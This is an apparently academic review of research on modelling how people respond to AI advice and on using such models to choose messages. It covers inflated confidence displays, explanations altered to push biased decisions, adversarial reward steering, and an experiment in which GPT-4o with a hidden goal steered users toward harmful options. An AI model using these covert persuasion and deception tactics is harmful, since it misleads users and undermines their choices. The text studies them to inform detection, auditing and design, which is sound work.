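In the face-judging experiment, Kovach and colleagues studied what people do when they don't know how an AI produces its recommendations. Each recommendation was only "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21". Half of the participants learned nothing about the AI's accuracy, and the other half learned that it was right about 76% of the time and how accurate it was for each age group.

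The researchers compared a Grether-type rule, which gives adjustable weights to the prior and the evidence, with two simpler kinds of rule. Under the contraction rule, people move a fixed share of the way from their own belief to a target. Under inertial updating, people who already agree with the recommendation keep their belief, and everyone else moves part of the way to the nearest belief that agrees with it. That nearest belief is 50% in the basic version and is estimated from the data in a more flexible one.

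The table gives the probability of "over 21" after the AI says "over 21", for three starting beliefs. The first row approximates people's average responses. The other rows follow from the AI's error rates or from values the researchers fitted to all the responses.

| | Starts at 2.5% | Starts at 45% | Starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people did | 32% | 53% | 95% |
| Bayes' rule | 7% | 69% | 98% |
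| Grether-type rule | 10% | 62% | 95% |
| Contraction rule | 27% | 57% | 92% |
| Inertial updating, 50% threshold | 29% | 48% | 95% |
| Inertial updating, fitted threshold | 29% | 54% | 95% |

People who were nearly certain moved much further than Bayes' rule implies when the AI contradicted them, while undecided people moved much less than it implies. Neither Bayes' rule nor the Grether-type rule can produce this pattern, because a belief close to 0% or 100% hardly moves under either rule.

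The Bayesian row assumes that the AI's mistakes are unrelated to what a participant can see in the photograph, but they probably are related, since a face that looks older than it is could mislead both the AI and the participant. People may also not have meant their extreme answers literally, as they usually gave them within five seconds. The Grether-type rule still fitted worse than the contraction rule and basic inertial updating when the researchers treated reports of 0% and 100% as less certain and dropped the assumption about the AI's mistakes.

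If people respond to medical warnings in the same way, the bare warning "more likely malignant" could have its largest effect on users who were almost sure their mole was harmless. A forecaster using Bayes' rule would expect those users to change their beliefs the least.

### Stated confidence and explanations

Telling people the AI's overall accuracy made little difference in this experiment. Those who were told estimated its accuracy at 68% afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and the two groups responded similarly to its recommendations. Both groups would have been right more often if they had followed the AI's advice more. Their answers were right 62% of the time before the advice and 66% after it, while the AI was right 76% of the time.

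The AI's confidence about a particular case can matter more. The people sorting photographs followed the AI more readily when it showed high confidence. However, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers point out in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* that most studies use an AI that is more accurate than people. In those studies, anything that makes people follow the AI more will tend to improve their answers.

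For example, a person and an AI might disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, with the AI right on 70 of them. If an explanation persuades the person to follow the AI 80% of the time instead of 50%, both when the AI is right and when it is wrong, the person gets 62 questions right instead of 50. If the AI is right on only 30, the same explanation lowers the person's total from 50 to 38. An experimenter who tested only the first AI might conclude that the explanation had helped people judge the advice.

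Explanations often seem to work in this indiscriminate way. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that, across studies, adding a simple explanation to a recommendation consistently leads people to rely too much on the recommendation. The suggested reason is that people don't think hard about either. One alternative is to give the explanation without the recommendation, so people have to reach the conclusion themselves.

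The best kind of help also seems to depend on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), showing the AI's predicted probabilities worked best for a visual reasoning task, while explanations written by a language model worked best for logic problems in words. Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, model each form of help as a change in how much weight people give to different pieces of information. Their model predicted decisions better than the alternatives they compared it with, and people with different thinking styles responded differently to the same help. A designer could use such predictions, for good or bad purposes, to choose what the AI shows people.

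### Predicting individuals on a new task

Much uncertainty remains even within the single task of judging faces. Kovach and colleagues report that inertial updating with a fitted threshold captured 95% of the variation that any rule could predict from a person's first belief and the AI's recommendation, while the Grether-type rule captured 42%. But most of the variation in responses could not be predicted from those two facts. On responses held back from fitting, inertial updating had an average squared error of 0.033, or a typical miss of about 18 percentage points. The published figures imply that assuming nobody ever changes their answer would give a typical miss of about 21 points.

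Fitting the rule to each person separately helped much more, cutting the typical miss to about 13 points. Inertial updating was the better predictor for 62% of participants, and the Grether-type rule was better for the other 38%. *Mix and Match* also argues against modelling one average decision-maker. It represents the population as a mixture of types, which can be inferred from limited data. *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* criticises models that treat reliance purely as a weighing of costs and benefits. A person's trust or mood may account for some of what a rule based on beliefs and recommendations can't predict.

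These error figures all come from people judging faces in rounds much like those used to fit the rules, so they don't show how well the rules would predict responses to a mole warning. Vafa and colleagues likewise tested BERT on questions from the same 79 tasks they had used to train it.

Some patterns appear across tasks. Kovach and colleagues compare their results with a study by Agarwal and colleagues, in which professional radiologists saw an AI's probabilities for diseases on X-rays. In both studies, a fitted Grether-type rule gave the AI's advice less weight than people's own judgement. In the three-task experiment, people who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of trust in automation started each task believing the AI was about 8 points more accurate, so a short questionnaire could improve a forecast for a new user.

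Effect sizes are less likely to carry over. In that same experiment, beliefs about the AI influenced delegation most in the grammar task and least in the picture task, where people already delegated a lot. A model fitted only to the grammar task would therefore overestimate how much a change in belief affects delegation in the picture task. Models trained on many experiments, such as the smaller relatives of Centaur, have a similar problem with new experiments. The mole adviser's developers could start with inertial updating from the study of faces, but they would have to re-estimate its threshold and weights using data from people looking at their own moles.

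## Using a model of the listener to choose what to say

Once a model can forecast how a person will respond to one message, it can do the same for twenty, and an AI system can send whichever message has the best predicted result. The procedure is much the same in every application. The developer predicts how the person would respond to each possible message, scores the predicted outcomes, and has the system send the message with the highest average score:

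best message = the m that maximises the sum, over all responses, of P(response | person, m) × score(response)

The human cognitive model supplies the probabilities, and the developer chooses the score.

Suppose the mole adviser can word its reply mildly, plainly or alarmingly, and its model predicts that the woman would then put her chance of cancer at 10%, 31% or 52% respectively. As before, a visit to the doctor is a loss of 1 for her, an untreated cancer is a loss of 4, and her consistency parameter is 2. One version of the adviser tries to minimise her expected loss, given the real risk that the mole is malignant. Another earns its owner a fee of 1 for every visit and tries to maximise fees.

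| Wording | Her predicted belief | Chance of a visit | Her expected loss if the real risk is 10% | Her expected loss if the real risk is 31% | Expected fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% | 23% | 0.54 | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| Plain | 31% | 61% | 0.77 | 1.09 | 0.61 |
| Alarming | 52% | 89% | 0.94 | 1.02 | 0.89 |

The fee-earning adviser always uses the alarming wording, while the other uses the mild wording when the risk is 10% and the alarming wording when it is 31%. Both rely on the same forecasts, so only the score makes one of them harmful. An inspector who looked only at moles with a 31% risk could not tell the two apart.

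Even the well-meaning adviser leaves the woman believing that a 31% risk is 52%, because its score depends only on what she does, not on whether her belief is true. Visiting is the better option for her, and frightening her makes her more likely to choose it. A developer who objects to this can add a penalty for false beliefs. If each percentage point of error adds 0.01 to the loss, the alarming wording has a loss of 1.23 and the plain wording 1.09, so the adviser uses the plain wording.

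### Persuading a listener who knows the rules

These forecasts assume that the woman doesn't know how the adviser picks its wording. If she knew that it used alarming words to earn fees, she would discount them. But *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that a speaker can still have a great deal of influence over a rational listener who knows exactly what the speaker is doing.

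In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict. Both think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if she thinks the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, including which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the full result. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and that he wants a conviction.

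With no investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict only the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones, and "innocent" for the rest. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people get a "guilty" report, and the other 40, all innocent, get an "innocent" report. A defendant with a "guilty" report is exactly 50% likely to be guilty. The two verdicts are then equally good for the judge, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts in that case. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty.

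The judge's beliefs are correct throughout. She believes 50% after 60 of the reports and 0% after the other 40, which averages to 30%, the same as her prior. Bayes' rule requires her average belief to equal her prior in any investigation. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction, so a speaker who can design the investigation freely can produce any spread of beliefs that averages to the prior. The prosecutor uses this freedom to bring as many defendants as possible up to the 50% threshold. This makes the judge certain that the other 40 are innocent, but he loses no convictions because she would have acquitted them anyway.

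The best result can also be found by graphing the prosecutor's chance of a conviction against the judge's belief. The chance is 0 for beliefs below 50% and 1 from 50% up. A straight line from 0 at a belief of 0% to 1 at a belief of 50% has a height of 0.6 at the prior of 30%, which is the highest chance of a conviction that any investigation can achieve. For other problems, the speaker draws the lowest curve that never falls below the graph and never bends upward, then reads its height at the prior. The speaker does best by revealing nothing if the graph is already dome-shaped, and by revealing everything if it is bowl-shaped.

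The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's investigation. She reaches the right verdict for 30 guilty and 40 innocent defendants, or 70 out of 100, and she would have been right just as often by acquitting everyone.

A fee-earning mole adviser could do something similar. Suppose it can identify malignant moles perfectly, and its users initially believe their mole has a 10% chance of being malignant. Under the strict choice rule, they see a doctor once that chance reaches 25%. If, in every 100 moles, the adviser flags all 10 malignant ones and 30 harmless ones, a flagged mole has a 25% chance of being malignant. All 40 users with flagged moles then go to the doctor, whereas none would if the adviser said nothing. But if users follow the noisy-rational rule with a consistency parameter of 2, the same policy raises visits only from about 23 to 27 per 100, because they have no sharp threshold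 to exploit.

Persuasion of this kind can also fail completely if the speaker has the wrong model of the listener. In Robertson's version of the example, the judge is averse to losses, and a prosecutor who underestimates this aversion cannot persuade her. For instance, if she needed a 60% chance of guilt before convicting, an investigation designed for a 50% threshold would produce no convictions, while one designed for a 60% threshold could produce convictions in 50 of 100 cases.

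Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, and describes the standard listener as someone who knows how the information was produced and applies Bayes' rule to it. Few users of an AI adviser fit that description. They rarely know its reporting rule, and nothing in the software requires it to report everything it found. The prosecutor's 60% conviction rate is therefore a poor forecast of what a company could achieve. It shows how much influence can remain even when the listener knows the reporting rule and reasons correctly. If the judge simply trusted the prosecutor, he could call every defendant guilty and have them all convicted.

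### Adjusting the confidence that an AI displays

The same procedure can help people make better use of advice. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) used it to decide how confident an AI should appear. They collected several thousand answers to questions about the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in online comments, and people's incomes. Participants answered, saw advice that was right about 80% of the time, and could then change their answer. The advice was really the average answer of earlier participants, standing in for an AI's prediction.

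People changed their answers about half the time, so the researchers built a reliance model with two stages. One small neural network predicts whether a person will change their answer at all, and another predicts by how much. The researchers then looked for the display that would lead to the best final answers according to this model. They varied two numbers:

displayed log odds = stretch × actual log odds + boost

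The odds are the AI's odds that its recommended answer is right. With a stretch of 1 and a boost of 1, the AI displays 80% when it is 60% confident, and it never displays less than 73%. The best setting had a large boost, which the researchers take to mean that hesitant advice doesn't help people much.

They then tested the adjusted display on new participants, 50 for each type of question. For nearly every type, Americans' accuracy and confidence rose more with the adjusted display than with the original. In Britain, where they tested only two types, final accuracy with the adjusted display was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities.

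The advice was more accurate than the participants, as in most studies of AI confidence, so anything that made people follow it more would tend to help. The gains were larger for paintings and cities, where the advice was right about 90% of the time, than for the other two types, where it was right 78% of the time. These results don't show that people became better at telling good advice from bad.

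### What is wrong with a tuned display

An AI that is 60% confident but displays 80% gives its user a false number. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their display can mislead people, and say the method is not suitable for practical use. The woman with the mole might use the number for something the developers never modelled, such as deciding whether to tell her family. She might also notice that "80%" warnings are right only 60% of the time, and start to discount them. The model of her behaviour would then be out of date, and a developer who refitted it might be tempted to raise the displayed confidence again. The researchers assumed that people's behaviour stays the same, and list this as a limitation.

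One reply is that honestly reported confidence can also lead people to bad decisions. An AI's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right, so that, for example, the AI is right 60% of the time when it says 60%. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that even perfectly calibrated confidence can leave a sensible user making worse decisions than the available information allows, where a sensible user is one who becomes more willing to act as either the AI's confidence or their own rises. Suppose equal numbers of moles fall into each cell of this table, which gives the share that are malignant.

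| | AI says 40% | AI says 60% |
|---|---|---|
| User thinks the mole looks harmless | 10% | 70% |
| User thinks the mole looks suspicious | 70% | 50% |

The AI's figures are correct on average, since the columns average 40% and 60%. If surgery is worthwhile only when the chance of malignancy is above 60%, the best policy is to operate only on moles in the two 70% cells. But a user who operates on suspicious moles rated 40% will surely also operate on suspicious moles rated 60%, only half of which are malignant. The theorem is a good reason to design displays that take into account what the user already knows, but it doesn't make a false number any more acceptable.

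The best way to adjust a display also depends on the developer's goal. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer, before and after practising with a neural network that was right 94% of the time. One group saw the network's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy because its developers had trained it on human judgements. A second group saw corrected probabilities, and a third saw only the network's verdicts. When everyone later judged new images alone, only the group that had seen the cautious probabilities had become better calibrated. Its average squared calibration error fell from 0.063 to about 0.041, roughly equivalent to going from 25 percentage points to 20. All three groups became 3 or 4 percentage points more accurate, with no clear difference between them, so the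 cautious display mainly taught people to be less certain.

Vodrahalli and colleagues improved people's next answer by overstating the AI's confidence, but in the blood cell study, understating the AI's confidence improved people's judgement after the AI was removed. A developer who measured only the next answer could therefore choose a display that leaves users worse at judging alone. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* also cites evidence that people's self-confidence drifts towards the AI's average confidence, which made already overconfident people worse calibrated.

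In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall but put in less effort when the AI was confident. Raising the displayed confidence could therefore correct the underweighting but reduce effort further. Their method for choosing when to show AI predictions avoids detailed assumptions about how people think, and they report that it accurately predicted the performance of policies they had not used to fit it. A designer may therefore be able to choose well without a full model of the user.

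### Saying less

A developer can also change people's decisions without displaying a false number. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested this with an AI that scored how likely loan applicants were to repay. They recruited 150 loan specialists to approve or reject simplified versions of real applications, with a bonus of $0.10 for each correct decision. Some participants got no AI help, some saw the exact score, and the rest learned only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

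Participants did best with a threshold of 50%, which was optimal according to the theory behind the experiment. They were right 4 percentage points more often than participants who saw the full score, and decided about 7% faster. They were right 6 points more often than participants without AI.

Less information can lead to better decisions when people misuse an AI's exact score. Suppose a specialist gives the score too little weight. She wrongly rejects an applicant with a score of 60% because the application looks weak, but she would approve a similar applicant with a score of 90%. If the AI truthfully tells her only that the score is above 50%, she can't tell the two apart and may approve both, because applicants in that range are usually good.

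This worked in the experiment partly because the specialists' own judgement added nothing to the AI's score as a predictor of repayment, so they would have done best by following the AI every time. The woman with the mole, however, may know things that a photograph doesn't show, such as whether the mole has changed. That knowledge should perhaps decide what she does if the score is 55%, but probably not if it is 95%. If the AI only said yes, she couldn't tell which score it had given.

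The AI also helped some specialists more than others. Men gained nearly four times as much as women, although the two groups did about equally well without it. Dreyfuss and Hoong predict from their model that using past decisions to choose a threshold for each specialist would change the threshold for about 45% of them and raise accuracy by another 2.5 points. They have registered a further experiment, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), that adapts the signals to individual loan underwriters.

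Dreyfuss and Hoong say that their method modifies signals without deception. That description seems fair when participants know the threshold and the designer wants them to make accurate decisions. But a company can simplify advice for its own benefit. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) analyses a provider that shares the losses from wrong decisions and whose advice affects whether a human decision-maker pays for a closer review. The provider's best strategy is to group cases by whether it wants a review to happen. It may then send the same message about two cases that, without a review, call for opposite decisions.

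### Correcting false beliefs about the system

Sometimes the most useful message is about what the AI itself knows. Suppose the woman once told the adviser that her mother had melanoma, and assumes it considered this when it called her mole harmless. If the adviser looked only at the photograph, it should tell her so. To notice her mistake, it needs a second-order model, which represents what she believes about the adviser's knowledge.

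In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) built an AI learner with a model of this kind. A human teacher has a secret rule for sorting cards into two bins by colour, fill, number or shape. For example, red cards go in the first bin, blue cards in the second, and green cards in either. The teacher places one card at a time, the learner comments on what it has understood, and the teacher stops when they think the learner knows the rule.

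Teachers can go wrong because they know the answer. They may keep placing red and blue cards, which look like good examples of the rule, and forget to show that shape doesn't matter. They may also expect the learner to think about colour because they are thinking about it themselves. The learner keeps several models of the teacher, with and without these biases, and gives more weight to the ones that better predict which cards the teacher places. When the learner infers that the teacher is wrong about what the learner knows, it corrects them. For example, it may reply that the teacher seems to be teaching a rule about shape, but that the learner hasn't yet ruled out a rule about fill.

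The researchers compared this learner with two simpler ones in a study of 35 people and analysed the results from 30 of them. The simpler learners could not comment on the teacher's beliefs, so to make the comparison fairer, the researchers let them give two ordinary comments at a time. One did this at moments chosen by the second-order model, and the other at random moments. After double comments, teachers placed more informative cards with the second-order learner than with either of the others. They also rated its feedback more useful, at 3.6 on average compared with 3.1 for the others. Timing seemed to matter too, because after single comments, both learners that used the model's timing got more informative cards than the one with random timing.

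Better cards did not clearly make the teaching more efficient. Teachers placed somewhat fewer cards before successfully ending a session, but the overall difference between the three learners was not statistically significant. Session length and the number of unnecessary cards did not detectably differ, and teachers felt no more confident with the second-order learner. Many said they couldn't tell the learners apart. Callaghan and colleagues think the task may have been too easy to show larger benefits, and they modelled only two biases. Still, the learner influenced people by giving them true information about itself, which avoids the main objection to a tuned confidence display.

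### One method, with good and bad targets

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested whether the same kind of model can both improve people's decisions and make them worse. Each participant worked on one of four tasks: judging whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was biased, or whether a text was toxic. Participants saw an AI's recommendation and an explanation showing how much each feature of the case had contributed to it.

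The researchers recorded the decisions of 272 people, then trained a neural network for each task to predict those decisions from the case, the AI's recommendation and the explanation. On decisions held back from training, the networks' accuracy ranged from 65% on the biased texts task to 79% on the reoffending task. The researchers then chose a target decision for each case and used the network to find an explanation that would push people towards it. The AI's recommendation stayed the same, and the altered explanation still had to support it.

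In the harmful condition, the targets were prejudiced, favouring the judgements that men but not women earned more than $50,000 and that Black but not white defendants would reoffend. For the two text tasks, the targets depended on a text's political leaning or on the race of the people it attacked. In the helpful condition, the target was the answer found by statistically combining the AI's recommendation with people's independent judgements, which was generally more accurate than either alone. New participants saw either the altered explanations or ordinary ones.

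| Task | Effect of the harmful explanations | Effect of the helpful explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Income | More unfair false positives | More accurate |
| Reoffending | More unfair false positives | More accurate |
| Biased texts | More unfair false negatives | More accurate |
| Toxic texts | Weak evidence of more unfair false positives | No clear difference |

"More unfair" means a wider gap between the two groups' error rates. An example of a false positive is predicting that someone will reoffend when they don't. Li and Yin tested false positives and false negatives in all four tasks and found clear evidence of harm in three of the eight comparisons. They mainly report whether the effects were statistically significant, not how large they were, so their results are better evidence that this influence is possible than of how much damage it would do. The helpful explanations made no difference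 for toxic texts, probably because people were already right more than 80% of the time.

Participants rated the altered explanations about the same as ordinary ones for transparency, usefulness, trust and several other qualities. Li and Yin conclude from this that people generally failed to notice anything odd about the altered ones. But the ratings don't show how many people noticed, since a person can doubt an explanation and still give it an average rating. Each participant also saw only one kind of explanation and had nothing to compare it with. The ratings do suggest that a company couldn't rely on user satisfaction surveys to reveal the problem.

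The behaviour models did not have to be very accurate. The network for biased texts was wrong about a third of the time, yet the explanations based on it still changed people's decisions in both directions. Someone who wants to influence many decisions can tolerate frequent failures, but a doctor choosing what to tell one patient can't. The data were also cheap, since the 272 participants received a base payment of $1.20 each, or about $330 in total before bonuses.

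Even the helpful explanations did not show why the AI had made its recommendation, because the researchers designed them for their effect on people, without access to the AI's workings. A defendant challenging the prediction that he would reoffend could waste time arguing about a feature that had hardly affected the prediction.

### Steering people with rewards, and detecting it

An AI system can also steer people without saying anything, by controlling what happens after each choice they make. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained neural networks to imitate how people choose. They trained a second program, the adversary, to steer those networks towards a chosen pattern of behaviour, then tested the adversary on real people.

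The adversary moved people's behaviour towards its target in three tasks. In the first, people repeatedly chose between two options that sometimes paid a reward. In the second, they had to respond to one signal and hold back when they saw another. In the third, they repeatedly handed money to a partner, played by the adversary, who decided how much to repay. The networks that stood in for people had only 3 to 10 units, so a model can be useful for steering people in a narrow task even if it is much smaller than Centaur.

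For the repayment task, Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' earnings fair. As in the study of explanations, the model of human behaviour was the same for both, and only the score differed.

George, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Attractor Inversion*, reanalysed the first two tasks to find out how the steering works and whether anyone could detect it. They used networks with only four units, small enough to examine directly. For each person, they calculated where the person's preference would settle if a particular event kept happening, such as choosing one option and getting no reward. In the first task, the adversary moved this resting point from −0.24 to 1.11 in log odds by controlling the rewards, so a person who would have settled at choosing an option 44% of the time would instead settle at about 75%. The researchers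 conclude that the adversary changes people's general tendencies rather than influencing each choice separately.

They propose an audit based on this result. An auditor would fit a small network to the record of each user's choices, calculate the resting point, and flag users whose resting point had moved outside the normal range. This could reveal steering even if no single reward looked suspicious. But people's habits also change for innocent reasons, so the auditor would need data from similar users whom nobody had tried to steer. A patient manipulator might also avoid detection by keeping every user within the normal range. The evidence comes from two simple laboratory tasks, whereas a conversation with an adviser has no fixed set of choices and rewards to analyse.

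George and colleagues also found that people's resting points beforehand predicted how susceptible they would be, with a correlation of −0.60. The roughly 36% who resisted the steering had initially been close to indifferent between the options. The researchers suggest using such measurements to identify people at risk before manipulation begins. A company that wanted to manipulate its users could use the same measurements to decide whom to target. It would already have the records of users' choices, while an outside auditor would have to request them.

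## Manipulation and persuasion by conversational AI

An auditor looking for manipulation in a conversation has to decide what counts as manipulation. The first section used a common definition, influence that works by bypassing a person's reasoning or exploiting its weaknesses. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed other definitions, and some ordinary messages are manipulative under one definition but not another.

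### Tests for manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find four ingredients in the rival definitions: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its score in training. If the mole adviser's owner trains it to earn referral fees, it has an incentive to frighten the woman. It may still never frighten her, perhaps because it never produced an alarming message during training.

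Intent separates a systematic pattern from an accident. On Carroll and colleagues' definition, an AI adviser intends to frighten a user if we can understand it as planning how her fear will serve its objective. One possible test is to change what fear leads to. An adviser that frightens users to get them to see a doctor would change its wording if frightened users stopped going. The philosopher Marcia Baron sets a lower bar for manipulation. On her account, a manipulator may simply want a result and be reckless about how to get it.

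Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) calls "hidden influence" the most influential view of manipulation, but warns against tying manipulation too closely to hidden influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective the user can't see. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness. When a person knows about an influence, they call it persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she doesn't.

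Harm is difficult to use as a test of manipulation because people disagree about which changes are bad. One definition, by Kenton and colleagues, combines harm with bypassed reason. It requires that the person doesn't deliberate properly, that they end up in a faulty state of mind, and that there are repercussions. Kenton and colleagues admit that this might cover a harmless story that plays on the emotions. Philosophers have defined manipulation by bypassed reason alone, or as trickery or pressure. Bypassed reason is also difficult to use as a test. For example, graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body may give smokers no new information, but they don't seem clearly manipulative.

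### A true but selective argument

Someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real, recent crashes. The mole adviser could also mislead the woman with true statements. Suppose it checks four features of the mole, and each is irregular in two-thirds of malignant moles and one-third of harmless ones, independently of the others. An irregular feature then doubles the odds of cancer, and a regular one halves them. The adviser finds two of each, so the woman's chance of cancer should stay at 10%. But if it mentions only the irregular features, and she assumes it checked nothing else, she multiplies her odds by 4 and ends up at 31%.

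She reasoned correctly from a wrong model of the adviser, so a test based on bypassed reason might not count this case as manipulation. The trickery account does count it, because the adviser led her to a false belief. The covertness test gives no clear answer until we specify what must be hidden, because she can see that the adviser is trying to worry her but not what it left out.

A practical version of the covertness test is whether the message would still work on someone who knew how the speaker chose it. If she knew that the adviser checks four features and mentions only irregular ones, she would infer that the other two were regular and stay at 10%. The prosecutor in the last section, by contrast, gets his convictions from a judge who knows exactly how he designed the investigation.

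### A helpful nudge that nobody notices

A nudge steers people by changing how their options are presented, without removing any or changing what they cost. Carroll and colleagues give the example of organ donor forms, where changing the default greatly increases registrations because people tend to keep it. Suppose the adviser's booking page preselects the earliest appointment. The woman accepts it without noticing she had a choice, and it is the one she would have picked after some thought.

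| Test | True but selective warning | Helpful default |
|---|---|---|
| Covertness | Yes, if hiding the selection counts | Yes |
| Bypassed reason | No | Yes |
| Incentive or intent | Yes, if the owner earns from visits | Yes, if the designer chose it to raise bookings |
| Harm | Yes, if the visit isn't worth it to her | No, unless losing the chance to decide is a harm |

Preselecting the early appointment counts as manipulation under a definition that requires only hidden influence, but not under one that requires harm. It also helps to ask whether disclosure would change people's choice. Many would probably keep the early appointment after learning why the page had selected it, in which case the influence doesn't depend on their ignorance.

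Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they would like a system to influence them, and asking afterwards whether they approve of the change. The advance answer seems safer, since Alice, whose assistant made her stop worrying about junk food, would have approved afterwards.

### A trial of hidden goals

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested hidden influence on 233 people. Each participant considered three imagined situations, either purchases (such as a fitness tracker) or emotional problems (such as a conflict with a close friend). Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that was over budget, and a cheap one with a costly subscription. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an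 assistant for at least ten turns.

All the assistants ran on GPT-4o. The neutral one had instructions to help the user. The manipulative one had a hidden goal. It scored 100 points if the user came to prefer a particular harmful option, nothing if they preferred the good one, and 50 if they preferred either of the other two. A third assistant had the same goal plus a list of manipulation strategies from psychology, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

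| Share of cases | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, including 35.8% for the neutral assistant, but the gap is wide either way.

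The strategies made almost no difference to how often people switched. With the strategies, ratings changed somewhat more for purchases and less for emotional problems. GPT-4o's training text presumably already included most of these tactics, so the list may have added little. It may also have made the assistant clumsier. Among people who discussed purchases, 28.9% of those who used the third assistant mentioned signs of hidden motives without being asked about them, compared with 13.2% of those whose assistant had only the goal.

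Both manipulative assistants had the participant's personality scores and instructions to reason about the participant's beliefs, wants, emotions and vulnerabilities before each reply. The trial never removed these, so it can't show how much they contributed or whether the goal alone would have been enough. It also didn't include an assistant that argued openly for the harmful option, so it can't show how much the secrecy mattered. Participants didn't spend their own money or live with the results of their choices.

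### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments that separately tested factors that might make an AI persuasive. In these experiments, 19 language models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The table shows how much each change to the AI added to the shift in opinion.

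| Change | Extra shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personalising the arguments | 0.43 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (commercial models) | 0.63 |
| Using ten times the computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the AI to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.32 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.50 |

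The researchers personalised the arguments in three ways, none of which added more than one point. They put the person's first rating and written reasons into the prompt, fine-tuned models on such information and nine facts such as age and party, or gave all of it to the reward model.

The reward model, a program trained on 56,283 conversations, read the conversation so far and predicted how much the person's belief would change. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted change. With this method, a small open model that could run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

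Most of the successful changes also led the AI to make more factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with a shift of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between versions. Approaches that depend on understanding the listener did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive. These included reframing an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's own experiences.

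### More claims, less accuracy

In fact-checking, 81% of the claims in these conversations were rated accurate, but the share was lower under the most persuasive settings. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Under the combination of settings they estimated to be most persuasive, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

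The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Fine-tuning on successful conversations made the open models more accurate without making them less persuasive. A model producing many claims seems to run out of accurate ones. If so, a developer could perhaps remove the errors and keep much of the persuasive effect.

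Listeners are unlikely to filter out false claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's sense that the persuader had made things up. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) similarly found that people trusted wrong AI answers nearly as much as right ones, especially when the explanations sounded like an expert's.

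### AI against expert persuaders

The 2026 experiments compared AI systems with people who persuade for a living or for sport. Participants didn't know whether their partner was human.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
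| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. Their coaching consisted of practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

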